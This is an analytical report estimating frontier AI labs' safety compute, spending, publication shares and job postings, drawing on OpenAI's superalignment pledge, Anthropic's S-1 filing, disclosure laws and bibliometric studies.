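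Running a monitor is also different from researching how to build one, so the overhead belongs in a broad count but not in a narrow one. If monitoring counts as a safety effort under the 2024 version of the pledge, OpenAI could match a fifth of its 2023 fleet just by monitoring inference on about 103,000 H100 equivalents. That is the size of the whole 2023 fleet and 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could then meet the pledge without doing any additional research on superintelligence.

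The overhead's one advantage over the 2023 pledge is that it grows with the company. If OpenAI triples the work it monitors and keeps the same method, the compute for monitoring triples too.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders have reasonable estimates of some compute totals and almost nothing on the part that goes to safety research.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Only 9.6% of that went to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. That remainder must include most of its safety research. Some safety work takes place in the final runs, since companies train a model to refuse dangerous requests as part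 of making it.

The method explains why outsiders can go no further. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final run from the number of arithmetic operations it took:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second would take about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips achieved a quarter of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.2 million. Analysts can often estimate the operations used to train a released model from its size and training data, but they have no comparable information about a safety team's unpublished experiments.

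The pattern holds at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though these estimates have wide margins of error. Stock market filings can reveal a company's total research compute, but these totals don't show how much went to safety. Epoch AI also divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but safety work falls under at least the first three.

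A lab could report safety's share of compute as a share of its chips or of the calculations they perform, and the two can differ. Denain and Wu note that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between experiments. A safety team that holds 5% of a lab's chips may therefore perform less than 5% of its calculations.

The best source for total compute is Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which include both research and inference for customers.

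| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Electrical capacity disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated DeepMind share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its rival's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times a rough guess at the lab's share |
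| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

The ranges for total compute are widest for the two labs inside larger companies. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but Epoch AI has to estimate how much of each half runs DeepMind's models or research. If DeepMind announced that its safety researchers used 10,000 H100 equivalents, uncertainty about the total would still put their share of the lab's compute anywhere from 0.4% to 1%.

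Separating research compute from inference compute adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, which was half of its compute spending and bought the equivalent of some 900,000 H100s. It has weaker evidence for DeepMind, which it thinks may have had around a million H100 equivalents for research. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training.

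Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, the only figure that gives both the numerator and the denominator of a safety share. If Anthropic had at least as much compute then as at the end of 2025, and still gave at least half of it to research, safety work was using 36,000 H100 equivalents or more. On the narrow reading of "secured", OpenAI's 20% was a fifth of its 2023 fleet, or 20,600 H100 equivalents, so Anthropic's 6% was probably more computing power.

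The 6 per cent figure is Anthropic's own, covers a single week and relies on the company's definition of safety work. The safety share would have been unusually low if a large training run was under way that week, and unusually high if Anthropic was testing a model before release. A few months of weekly figures would show whether the week was typical.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published anything comparable. At the Musk trial, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The trial does not seem to have produced equivalent testimony on safety compute.

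### What safety researchers need

Even an exact safety share would be hard to interpret, because some safety work needs very few chips. Campbell's team at OpenAI thought about the risks of AGI, including the risk that a few companies would control too much of it. A team like that could get all the compute it asked for and still use very little of the company's total. Testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities takes more compute, but it only requires running the model, and the amount depends on the number and length of the tests.

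Other safety research involves training models, sometimes at several sizes to test whether a method still works on larger ones. The Superalignment team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its techniques could detect them. Its larger goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute", so the team could have made good use of a fifth of a company's chips.

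With the compute it had, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for future ones. A company that moves from research on future models to tests of current ones could reduce its safety compute without refusing any requests for it.

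The pledge was very large for the size of the team. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees and around 134 H100 equivalents for each of them. About 25 people remained on the Superalignment team when it closed, and a fifth of the fleet would have given each of them more than 800. An equal share for every employee would have given the team about 3% of the fleet. The comparison is crude, because much of the fleet served customers and many employees needed no chips at all. Still, the team could have received far less than 20% and had as much compute per person as the rest of the company. Kahn's sources did not compare the team's allocation with those of other research teams, which presumably had requests turned down as well.

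The refusals still matter, because OpenAI had made a public promise about this particular research and, by several accounts, repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Such refusals are better evidence of a shortage than a low share of computing power would be. A low level of requests may not mean that researchers have enough chips, since those who expect a refusal may stop asking or choose projects that need fewer.

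Compute needs per person are also rising as AI agents take over more of the work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Safety researchers can use the same agents to write code and run experiments. A team that had enough compute in 2025 could therefore be short of it now, even if it hasn't hired anyone. A lab that is struggling to recruit safety researchers could also expand its safety work by giving the researchers it already has more compute.

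The most useful figures would be how much compute safety teams requested and received, and the same figures for other research teams. A lab that allocates compute quarterly and takes requests in between, as OpenAI did in 2024, should already have most of these numbers.

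## How much money do the labs spend on safety, and what must they disclose?

Outsiders can estimate a lab's safety spending by adding the cost of its safety staff to the cost of the computing power they use. Before October 2026, both costs were largely guesswork. That month Anthropic became the first stand-alone frontier lab to publish its accounts when it filed its Form S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had published theirs in January.

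### Anthropic's accounts

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026. The three categories it listed make up nine-tenths of the total.

| Expense | First half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
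| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | About $1.7 billion | 10% |

These categories mostly group costs by what Anthropic bought, so safety spending is spread across them. Franzen gives no separate figure for safety or for research as a whole.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that most of its computing bill went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If R&D took two-thirds of the bill, it cost about $6 billion in six months, an annual rate of $12 billion. If it took barely more than half, the annual rate was about $9 billion.

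Either figure is far above the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI took those numbers from press reports of the company's projections, so they are less reliable than the S-1. Still, applying the same safety share to last year's research compute will probably give less than half of this year's amount.

A prospectus is also a sales document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, the lack of a prominent safety budget is poor evidence that the budget is small, since Anthropic might play down a large budget to avoid worrying investors or a small one to protect its reputation.

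### The other labs' accounts

Labs inside larger companies are harder to study. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet reported the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which also include philanthropy, some legal and finance functions, and certain fines. An outsider can't extract Google DeepMind's budget from that total, let alone its safety spending.

SpaceX has also gone public, but xAI's safety team would be too small to show up in SpaceX's accounts. The team reportedly has two or three people, so at $2 million each per year it would cost at most $6 million a year. The best public totals for OpenAI come from court testimony, press reports and Epoch AI's estimates.

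### An estimate from staff and compute

The calculation for the four labs in Olson's count is:

safety spending = (safety staff × cost per person) + (safety's share of research compute × spending on research compute)

Staff would cost between $373 million and $746 million a year, based on Olson's figure of about 373 people and a cost of $1 million to $2 million each.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that this range is about right. Its personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in half a year, or $1.26 million per person per year for the roughly 5,000 people it employed in June. The company was hiring quickly, so its average headcount over the six months must have been lower. If the average was 4,000, the annual cost would be about $1.6 million per person.

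Much of this cost may be shares rather than cash. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion after excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to about $2.3 billion. If all of that was stock pay within personnel expenses, the cash cost per person was about $340,000 a year. The true cash cost is probably higher, but an estimate of cash spending on safety research would still use less than $1 million per person.

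*Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned web page with few citations, also gives lower pay figures for most staff. According to the page, the labs pay senior researchers $800,000 to $2 million, mid-level researchers $400,000 to $800,000, and junior researchers $200,000 to $400,000. If all 373 people earned mid-level pay, their pay would total $150 million to $300 million.

Spending on research compute takes more guesswork. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research, as in 2025, its research compute will cost $25 billion. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute this year if its fourth-quarter spending matches its third. If two-thirds of that goes to research, its research compute will cost about $19 billion. Adding $16 billion for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI together brings the total for the four labs to $60 billion. The $16 billion is probably too low,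 since DeepMind alone may have had as much research compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

The last assumption is the share of that compute used for safety. The table uses 1% and 5% as illustrations, and Anthropic's own figure for one week in July was 6%.

| | $1 million per person | $2 million per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of research compute ($0.6 billion) | $0.97 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 5% of research compute ($3 billion) | $3.37 billion | $3.75 billion |

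The estimate depends mostly on the compute share. Raising it from 1% to 5% adds $2.4 billion, while doubling the cost per person adds less than $0.4 billion. The dispute over how many people work on safety at OpenAI also has little effect, since using the field survey's 15 instead of 200 would remove $370 million at most.

The share of research compute has not always mattered more than the cost per person. Raising the share from 1% to 5% adds more to the estimate than raising the cost per person from $1 million to $2 million only when research compute costs more than about $9 billion a year. At that level, the extra 4% equals the $373 million that the higher cost per person adds. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Anthropic alone has now probably passed $9 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that its total spending on compute is growing fourfold each year.

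The range is narrower if safety staff use as much compute as the average employee. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.90 on research compute for every dollar of personnel expenses. At that rate, the 373 people would use $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion of compute, or 1.2 to 2.4% of the $60 billion. Total safety spending would then be $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion.

That method probably underestimates the compute used by people who run experiments, because the average includes accountants and lawyers who run none. It may overestimate the compute used by Olson's 373 people, some of whom probably write policies or investigate misuse. Other companies also have different ratios. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, MiniMax spent about $3 on research compute for each dollar of staff costs and Z.ai about $2.50.

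### Anthropic on its own

Anthropic is the only lab for which both the compute bill and safety's share come from the company. Six per cent of $12 billion is $720 million a year. The figure would be about $540 million if research took only half of the compute bill.

The number of safety staff has little effect on the total. At $1.26 million each, 40 people would cost $50 million a year and 200 about $250 million. If Anthropic has 100 safety staff and the higher compute figure is right, it spends about $850 million a year on safety, or 2.5% of its operating expenses.

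This is the best-supported estimate for any lab, but it depends on the 6% figure, which comes from one week just after the six months covered by the accounts. If the safety team uses older, cheaper chips, its share of the cost would also be smaller than its share of the calculations. If only a third of what Anthropic counts as safety work was catastrophic-risk research, the compute for that research would cost $240 million a year.

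The Anthropic figure also makes the lowest estimate for the four labs, $970 million, hard to believe. If Anthropic spends $850 million, only $120 million is left for the other three. OpenAI's 200 safety staff alone would cost at least $200 million at $1 million each. Either the four labs together spend well over $1 billion, or Anthropic's 6% includes much work that Olson would not have counted as safety.

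### Where "100 to 1" comes from

Arguments about AI safety often rely on the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts this ratio at roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1.

| Source of safety spending | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropic funders | $150–250 million |
| Governments | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |
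| Total | $700 million–$1.25 billion |

The other side of the comparison is more than $100 billion of "AI capabilities investment". Dividing exactly $100 billion by the two totals gives ratios of 80 to 1 and 143 to 1, so the published range is consistent with an investment figure somewhat above $100 billion.

The page does not break down that $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion on research compute in 2025, so most of the money must have come from other companies or paid for something else, such as data centres. The 100 to 1 ratio therefore does not mean that a lab's researchers spend $100 on capabilities for each dollar on safety.

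The estimate of safety spending includes reinforcement learning from human feedback at the labs, military work by governments and fairness research at universities, little of which belongs in a narrow count. But it leaves almost nothing for compute, because the total is about equal to the same page's estimate of what the world's safety researchers cost, $550 million to $1.3 billion a year.

Compute was probably a large part of safety spending even in 2025. If safety work took 6% of Anthropic's research compute that year, it cost about $250 million, more than a third of the page's highest figure for all the labs combined. While the page seems to underestimate compute, it probably overestimates staff, since its 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers are roughly two to three times the 1,100 FTEs in the field survey. The two errors partly cancel out, so the total could be about right.

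Other percentages on the page don't match the headline ratio. The page puts safety's share of AI research and development at 1 to 3%, which would mean $33 to $100 of research for each dollar of safety, but says some labs, such as Anthropic, devote 5 to 8% to safety. These figures are compatible only if they use different denominators, which the page does not define. None is strong enough evidence to support an argument by itself.

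### Capital expenditure and contracts

The ratio is several times larger when capital expenditure replaces research spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital expenditure at nearly $700 billion for 2026. That is about 560 to 1,000 times the same $700 million to $1.25 billion of safety spending. Epoch AI cites a figure approaching $1 trillion, which raises the range to roughly 800 to 1,400 times.

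These ratios are poor measures of the labs' priorities. Some of the expenditure pays for power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so much of the capital expenditure pays for chips that other businesses use. The safety spending is also an estimate for 2025, a year earlier than the expenditure.

Capital expenditure can be misleading for a single lab, as Anthropic shows. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure was "just $482 million" in the first half of 2026, a rate of $0.96 billion a year. That is barely more than its estimated safety spending, so the ratio is close to 1 to 1. Capital expenditure is this low because Anthropic has rented nearly all its computing power.

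Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some of the data centres that other companies run for it. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's capital expenditure could rise very quickly, and the ratio with it.

Long-term contracts give the largest ratio of computing commitments to safety spending. Tully counted seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total, while Mowshowitz put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums cover several years; one equipment lease, for example, costs $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year. Comparing the whole sum with one year of safety spending makes safety's share look several times smaller than it is.

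The table compares each total with the $850 million a year estimated above.

| Anthropic's spending | Amount | Ratio to safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $0.96 billion a year | 1.1 to 1 |
| Research compute | $12 billion a year | 14 to 1 |
| All operating expenses | $34 billion a year | 40 to 1 |
| Computing contracts | $630 billion over several years | 740 to 1 |

The fairest comparison would be with all research spending, which includes research staff as well as compute. Even if every Anthropic employee were a researcher, staff would add only $6.3 billion to the $12 billion for compute. The ratio of all research spending to safety spending is therefore between 14 to 1 and 22 to 1, given the assumptions behind the $850 million safety estimate. That is much lower than 100 to 1, though Anthropic may well spend a larger share on safety than its rivals do.

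### Grants from outside the labs

Foundations, governments and universities also pay for safety research. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that they spend $300 million to $550 million a year. Capabilities investment of $100 billion would be 143 to 250 times the labs' own safety spending of $400 million to $700 million, and 80 to 143 times the total including outside money.

The outside money matters less if the labs spend more than that page assumes. If they spend $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, as the average-employee method suggests, the same outside money adds only about a quarter to the total.

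Comparing spending in dollars understates what outside funders contribute, because labs pay researchers more than independent safety organisations do. The page puts senior pay at those organisations at $250,000 to $600,000, roughly a third of its range for the labs. A $10 million grant could therefore employ about three times as many senior researchers outside a lab as inside one. Those researchers would probably have less access to frontier models and large clusters, so the comparison is most accurate for work that doesn't need either.

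Labs' grants to outside researchers are easy to count twice, once as the lab's spending and once as the recipient's. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. An estimate that includes these grants in OpenAI's spending should exclude them from the budgets of the universities that received them. Anthropic's charitable contributions count as safety spending only if the recipients use them for safety research.

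Outside money, such as a foundation's grant to a university, belongs in an estimate of how much the world spends on preventing an AI catastrophe, but not in an assessment of how a lab divides its own budget, since the lab doesn't provide that money.

### What the labs must disclose

None of the main disclosure rules appears to require a lab to publish how many people or how much money it devotes to safety. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, and securities rules require them to disclose their number of employees if it is material to understanding the business. A company can comply with both without revealing what its researchers work on.

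Anthropic could also disclose its safety spending in a report that its legal form requires. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires such companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their purpose. The report must include facts as well as aims, and safety's share of research compute would be an obvious fact to include. But the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, so it can leave that share out.

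California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures they follow the framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. None of these requirements makes a lab disclose the size of its safety team.

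The California law could still make voluntary figures more trustworthy, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A lab that included ordinary product work in its announced safety budget without saying so might be at legal risk. The prohibition could also discourage cautious lawyers from approving any figure.

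New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor may look at whether a safety team has enough people to do what the company's framework promises, but the team's size would not necessarily become public.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing resources directly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not define "appropriate" as a number or a share of the budget. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Meta declined to sign the code.

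Outside groups can use surveys to ask labs for information that the law doesn't require them to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sends companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices. Companies don't have to answer, and some have not. The grades combine many kinds of evidence, so a good grade does not show that a lab has a large safety team or budget.

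The White House announced the newest US commitments on 3 December 2026. It said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord they had signed in September. The announced commitment sets no minimum size for the teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still require the companies to report staff or spending.

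## What do the labs' publications and job postings show?

Labs' publications and job postings also provide public evidence of their priorities. Outsiders can count both, track them over several years and check each other's results without a company's cooperation. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Ho (2026) used job descriptions to infer Chinese labs' strategies. Both sources are limited because companies choose what to publish and which jobs to advertise, and they can change those choices without changing how they divide their resources.

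### Sorting research by title

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) compares three labs by the share of their published research that concerns safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's language model Gemini Flash 3 estimated, from the title alone, how likely each piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else.

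A piece counted as safety if its safety probability rounded to one. This rule undercounts safety when titles are ambiguous. For example, a post rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would count as non-safety, even though safety is its most likely topic.

The author then fitted a curve of joined straight segments to each company's results to estimate the chance that a piece published at a given time was about safety. The curve rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind and fell for Anthropic. The author had not expected the fall, and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. On recent output alone, people might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

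That conclusion is too strong for the data. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one title would move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The curve smooths out some of this noise by drawing on neighbouring years, but the companies' 90% confidence intervals still overlap or nearly do.

The three companies' outputs also differ in kind. A paper in DeepMind's index may have received far less attention from management than a post on a company's blog, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. The author thinks that, of the three shares, DeepMind's best reflects how researchers spend their time. Every piece has the same weight, so a short note by two people counts as much as a year's work by fifty.

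### Missing posts and unpublished work

Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which the study did not cover. A commenter supplied 15 examples, compiled by Anthropic's model Claude, of items that appear only there. The omission lowers Anthropic's safety share. It may also explain the downward trend, because several of the missing posts, including one on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, date from 2025. If the study had found 25 Anthropic posts for that year, 8 of them on safety, adding 14 missing safety posts would raise the safety share from 32% to 56% (22 of 39). The author agreed to include the blog in a second version.

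Another reason Google DeepMind's share is too low is that its index includes science papers unrelated to its Gemini models. If 60 of a lab's 100 papers are about biology or the weather and 10 are about safety, safety makes up 10% of all papers but 25% of those on general AI. This makes DeepMind look worse compared with the other two labs, but it affects the trend only if the amount of unrelated science changes.

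The most serious objection is that all three labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the published total omits much of their capabilities work and makes safety's share look too high. The study's author had assumed that successful results would be published after about six months. The commenter who raised the objection replied that labs seldom release such work at all, although many still publish safety research, including some that is commercially useful.

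A little algebra shows how large this bias can be. Let *s* be the true share of research that concerns safety, and *r* the number of times likelier a lab is to publish a piece of safety research than a piece of other research. Then:

published safety share = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

Suppose safety is 10% of a lab's research. If the lab publishes half of its safety work and a fifth of its other work, *r* is 2.5 and safety's share of its publications is 22%. If it then publishes only a twentieth of its other work, *r* rises to 10 and safety's share rises to 53%, even though no researchers have moved to safety.

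Some evidence suggests that labs have become more secretive. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found signs of a general decline in generative AI publications between 2023 and 2024, especially steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and the company's shift towards products may explain it. The slight rise in DeepMind's safety share could therefore come from fewer capabilities papers, and OpenAI's larger rise could have a similar cause.

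Labs hold back safety research too, which lowers the published share. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons: details of a safeguard can help people defeat it, some safety methods also make models more capable and so help competitors, and researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at DeepMind said they had trouble getting resources or permission to publish.

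Capabilities work is more valuable to competitors, so *r* is probably well above 1. But nobody outside the labs knows how large *r* is or how it has changed, so the trends in the title study are hard to interpret even with a complete set of posts. Anthropic's 6% figure for research compute avoids this problem because it also covers unpublished work.

### What the labs' safety papers are about

Delaney and colleagues come closest to a narrow count of papers. They looked for technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They excluded governance, fixes for models already in use, and defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity. A paper qualified if Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on its own website, or if its first author worked at one of them.

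Between January 2022 and July 2024 they found 80 papers, fewer than three a month for the three labs combined.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
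| Model organisms (models given a flaw so that researchers can study it) | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The researchers didn't count the labs' other papers, so the 80 safety papers can't be expressed as a share of all the labs' papers. The 80 include papers on training with human feedback, which is partly product work. Without those papers, the count drops to 49.

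The breakdown is now mostly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to gain little additional reason to study model organisms, interacting systems or safety by design. Anthropic has since published several posts on model organisms, and OpenAI now monitors its riskiest internal work for signs of misbehaviour. A funder who used the 2024 figures to find neglected subjects could easily pay for work that a lab is already doing.

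### Broader counts of papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as "safety and reliability" research. Such papers made up 15% of the companies' total (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities' (795 of 6,899).

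Of the companies' 2,540 papers, 383 are on safety, or about 15%. The study lists 2,157 company papers under "All Generative AI", but its figures add up to 9,439 only if that number excludes the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 therefore overstates the share, at 18%.

The 15% covers far more than catastrophic risk, because Strauss and colleagues also include bias, privacy, policy and the behaviour of products in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "evaluation", "benchmarking" and "security", which about half of the papers contained, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Their testing category includes performance benchmarks, so a paper that measures a model's capabilities could count as safety research. But they left out system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model and its safety tests. Much of the labs' testing for dangerous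 capabilities appears only there.

The companies' average is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because most of the papers came from Google. Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this method, the companies' safety share was 16%. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, had 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62, or about 8% of the total between them.

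Publication bias could also account for much of the 16%. If the companies were four times as likely to publish safety research as other research, the true share would be about 4.5%. The factor of four is illustrative, but a share based on publications needs a correction for this bias before anyone uses it to describe how labs divide their effort.

Unlike Olson, Strauss and colleagues use their data to argue that companies concentrate too much on alignment and pre-release testing, partly because of concern about existential risk, and neglect harms from products already in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. By their standard, a lab that moved researchers from those subjects to loss of control would be doing worse, even though its narrow count would rise.

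The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has the largest count of AI safety articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety research at about 2% of the world's AI research from 2018 to 2023, or some 45,000 articles. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in that time, but other AI research grew as well.

ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". That includes alignment, but also explainability, bias and ways to help people and machines work together. An article on whether a credit-scoring program discriminates counts as safety research. The definition excludes most work on privacy, which Strauss and colleagues would include. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier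 to apply the definition to every English-language AI article in its database.

ETO's newer figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Its figures for all AI research imply a total of about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share was about 3%. Part of the increase from 2% may come from changes to the database. Within the newer data, though, safety articles by American authors grew by 66% while all American AI articles grew by 35%, so safety's share of American AI research rose by almost a quarter.

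ETO also lists the ten companies with the most articles. The shares below come from dividing their safety articles by all their AI articles.

| Company | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Nvidia | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% |

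IBM has the highest share, and Meta's is close to Google's. Neither result fits what is known about catastrophic-risk research. The field survey counted 30 full-time technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and only 5 at Meta. The ranking makes more sense as a measure of work on reliable and explainable business software. OpenAI and Anthropic have too few articles to rank in the top ten.

ETO's shares are also lower than those of Strauss and colleagues because ETO covers all AI research, from medical imaging to self-driving cars. About one AI article in ten has a medical application, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The 3% is a fair estimate of how much AI research worldwide concerns safety in a broad sense, but a poor benchmark for a frontier lab, which should probably have a much higher share because it builds the systems that cause most of the concern.

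### Job postings

Labs publish work months after finishing it, but their job postings show what they want to do next. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the openings at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026.

Sales and related roles were the largest category of job openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a year, their share grew from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

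Denain and Hutcheson do not report a separate share for safety. If they counted safety researchers under research, then at most 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's were for catastrophic-risk researchers. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, so 7% would be at most about 50 jobs. Engineers who run safeguards could be counted in other categories.

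Growth in sales openings also lowers the share of openings for other roles. At Anthropic, non-sales roles fell from 83% of openings to 69%. A safety team with a constant share of non-sales openings would have seen its share of all openings fall by about a sixth, even if it was advertising more jobs.

Other sources count safety jobs, but they disagree about what to include. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website, listed 58 "Trust & Safety" openings at OpenAI in May 2026. That was about 9% of all openings, based on the site's figure of 195 sales roles as 29% of the total. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours selects jobs by hand, and in November it listed 28 safety, policy and security openings at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic. The two OpenAI counts may differ because they cover different jobs, rather than because OpenAI cut its safety hiring.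 Trust and safety teams also deal with spam, fraud and abusive content, and a careers adviser concerned with catastrophic risk has little reason to list those jobs.

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent misuse of its models. Some of the jobs dealt with nuclear weapons or explosives, and others with financial scams. Even the analysts who enforce the rules on radiological and nuclear harms belong only in a broad count of safety staff. Anthropic told Axios that it employed "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, which is far more than the field survey's 40 and presumably includes many such analysts.

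Job categories can exclude the researchers a reader most wants to count. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, used an AI coding tool to sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its "Safety/Security" category combined AI safety with trust and safety and ordinary security engineering, but it placed alignment and interpretability under research. The size of the "Safety/Security" category therefore doesn't show how many alignment researchers the labs were seeking.

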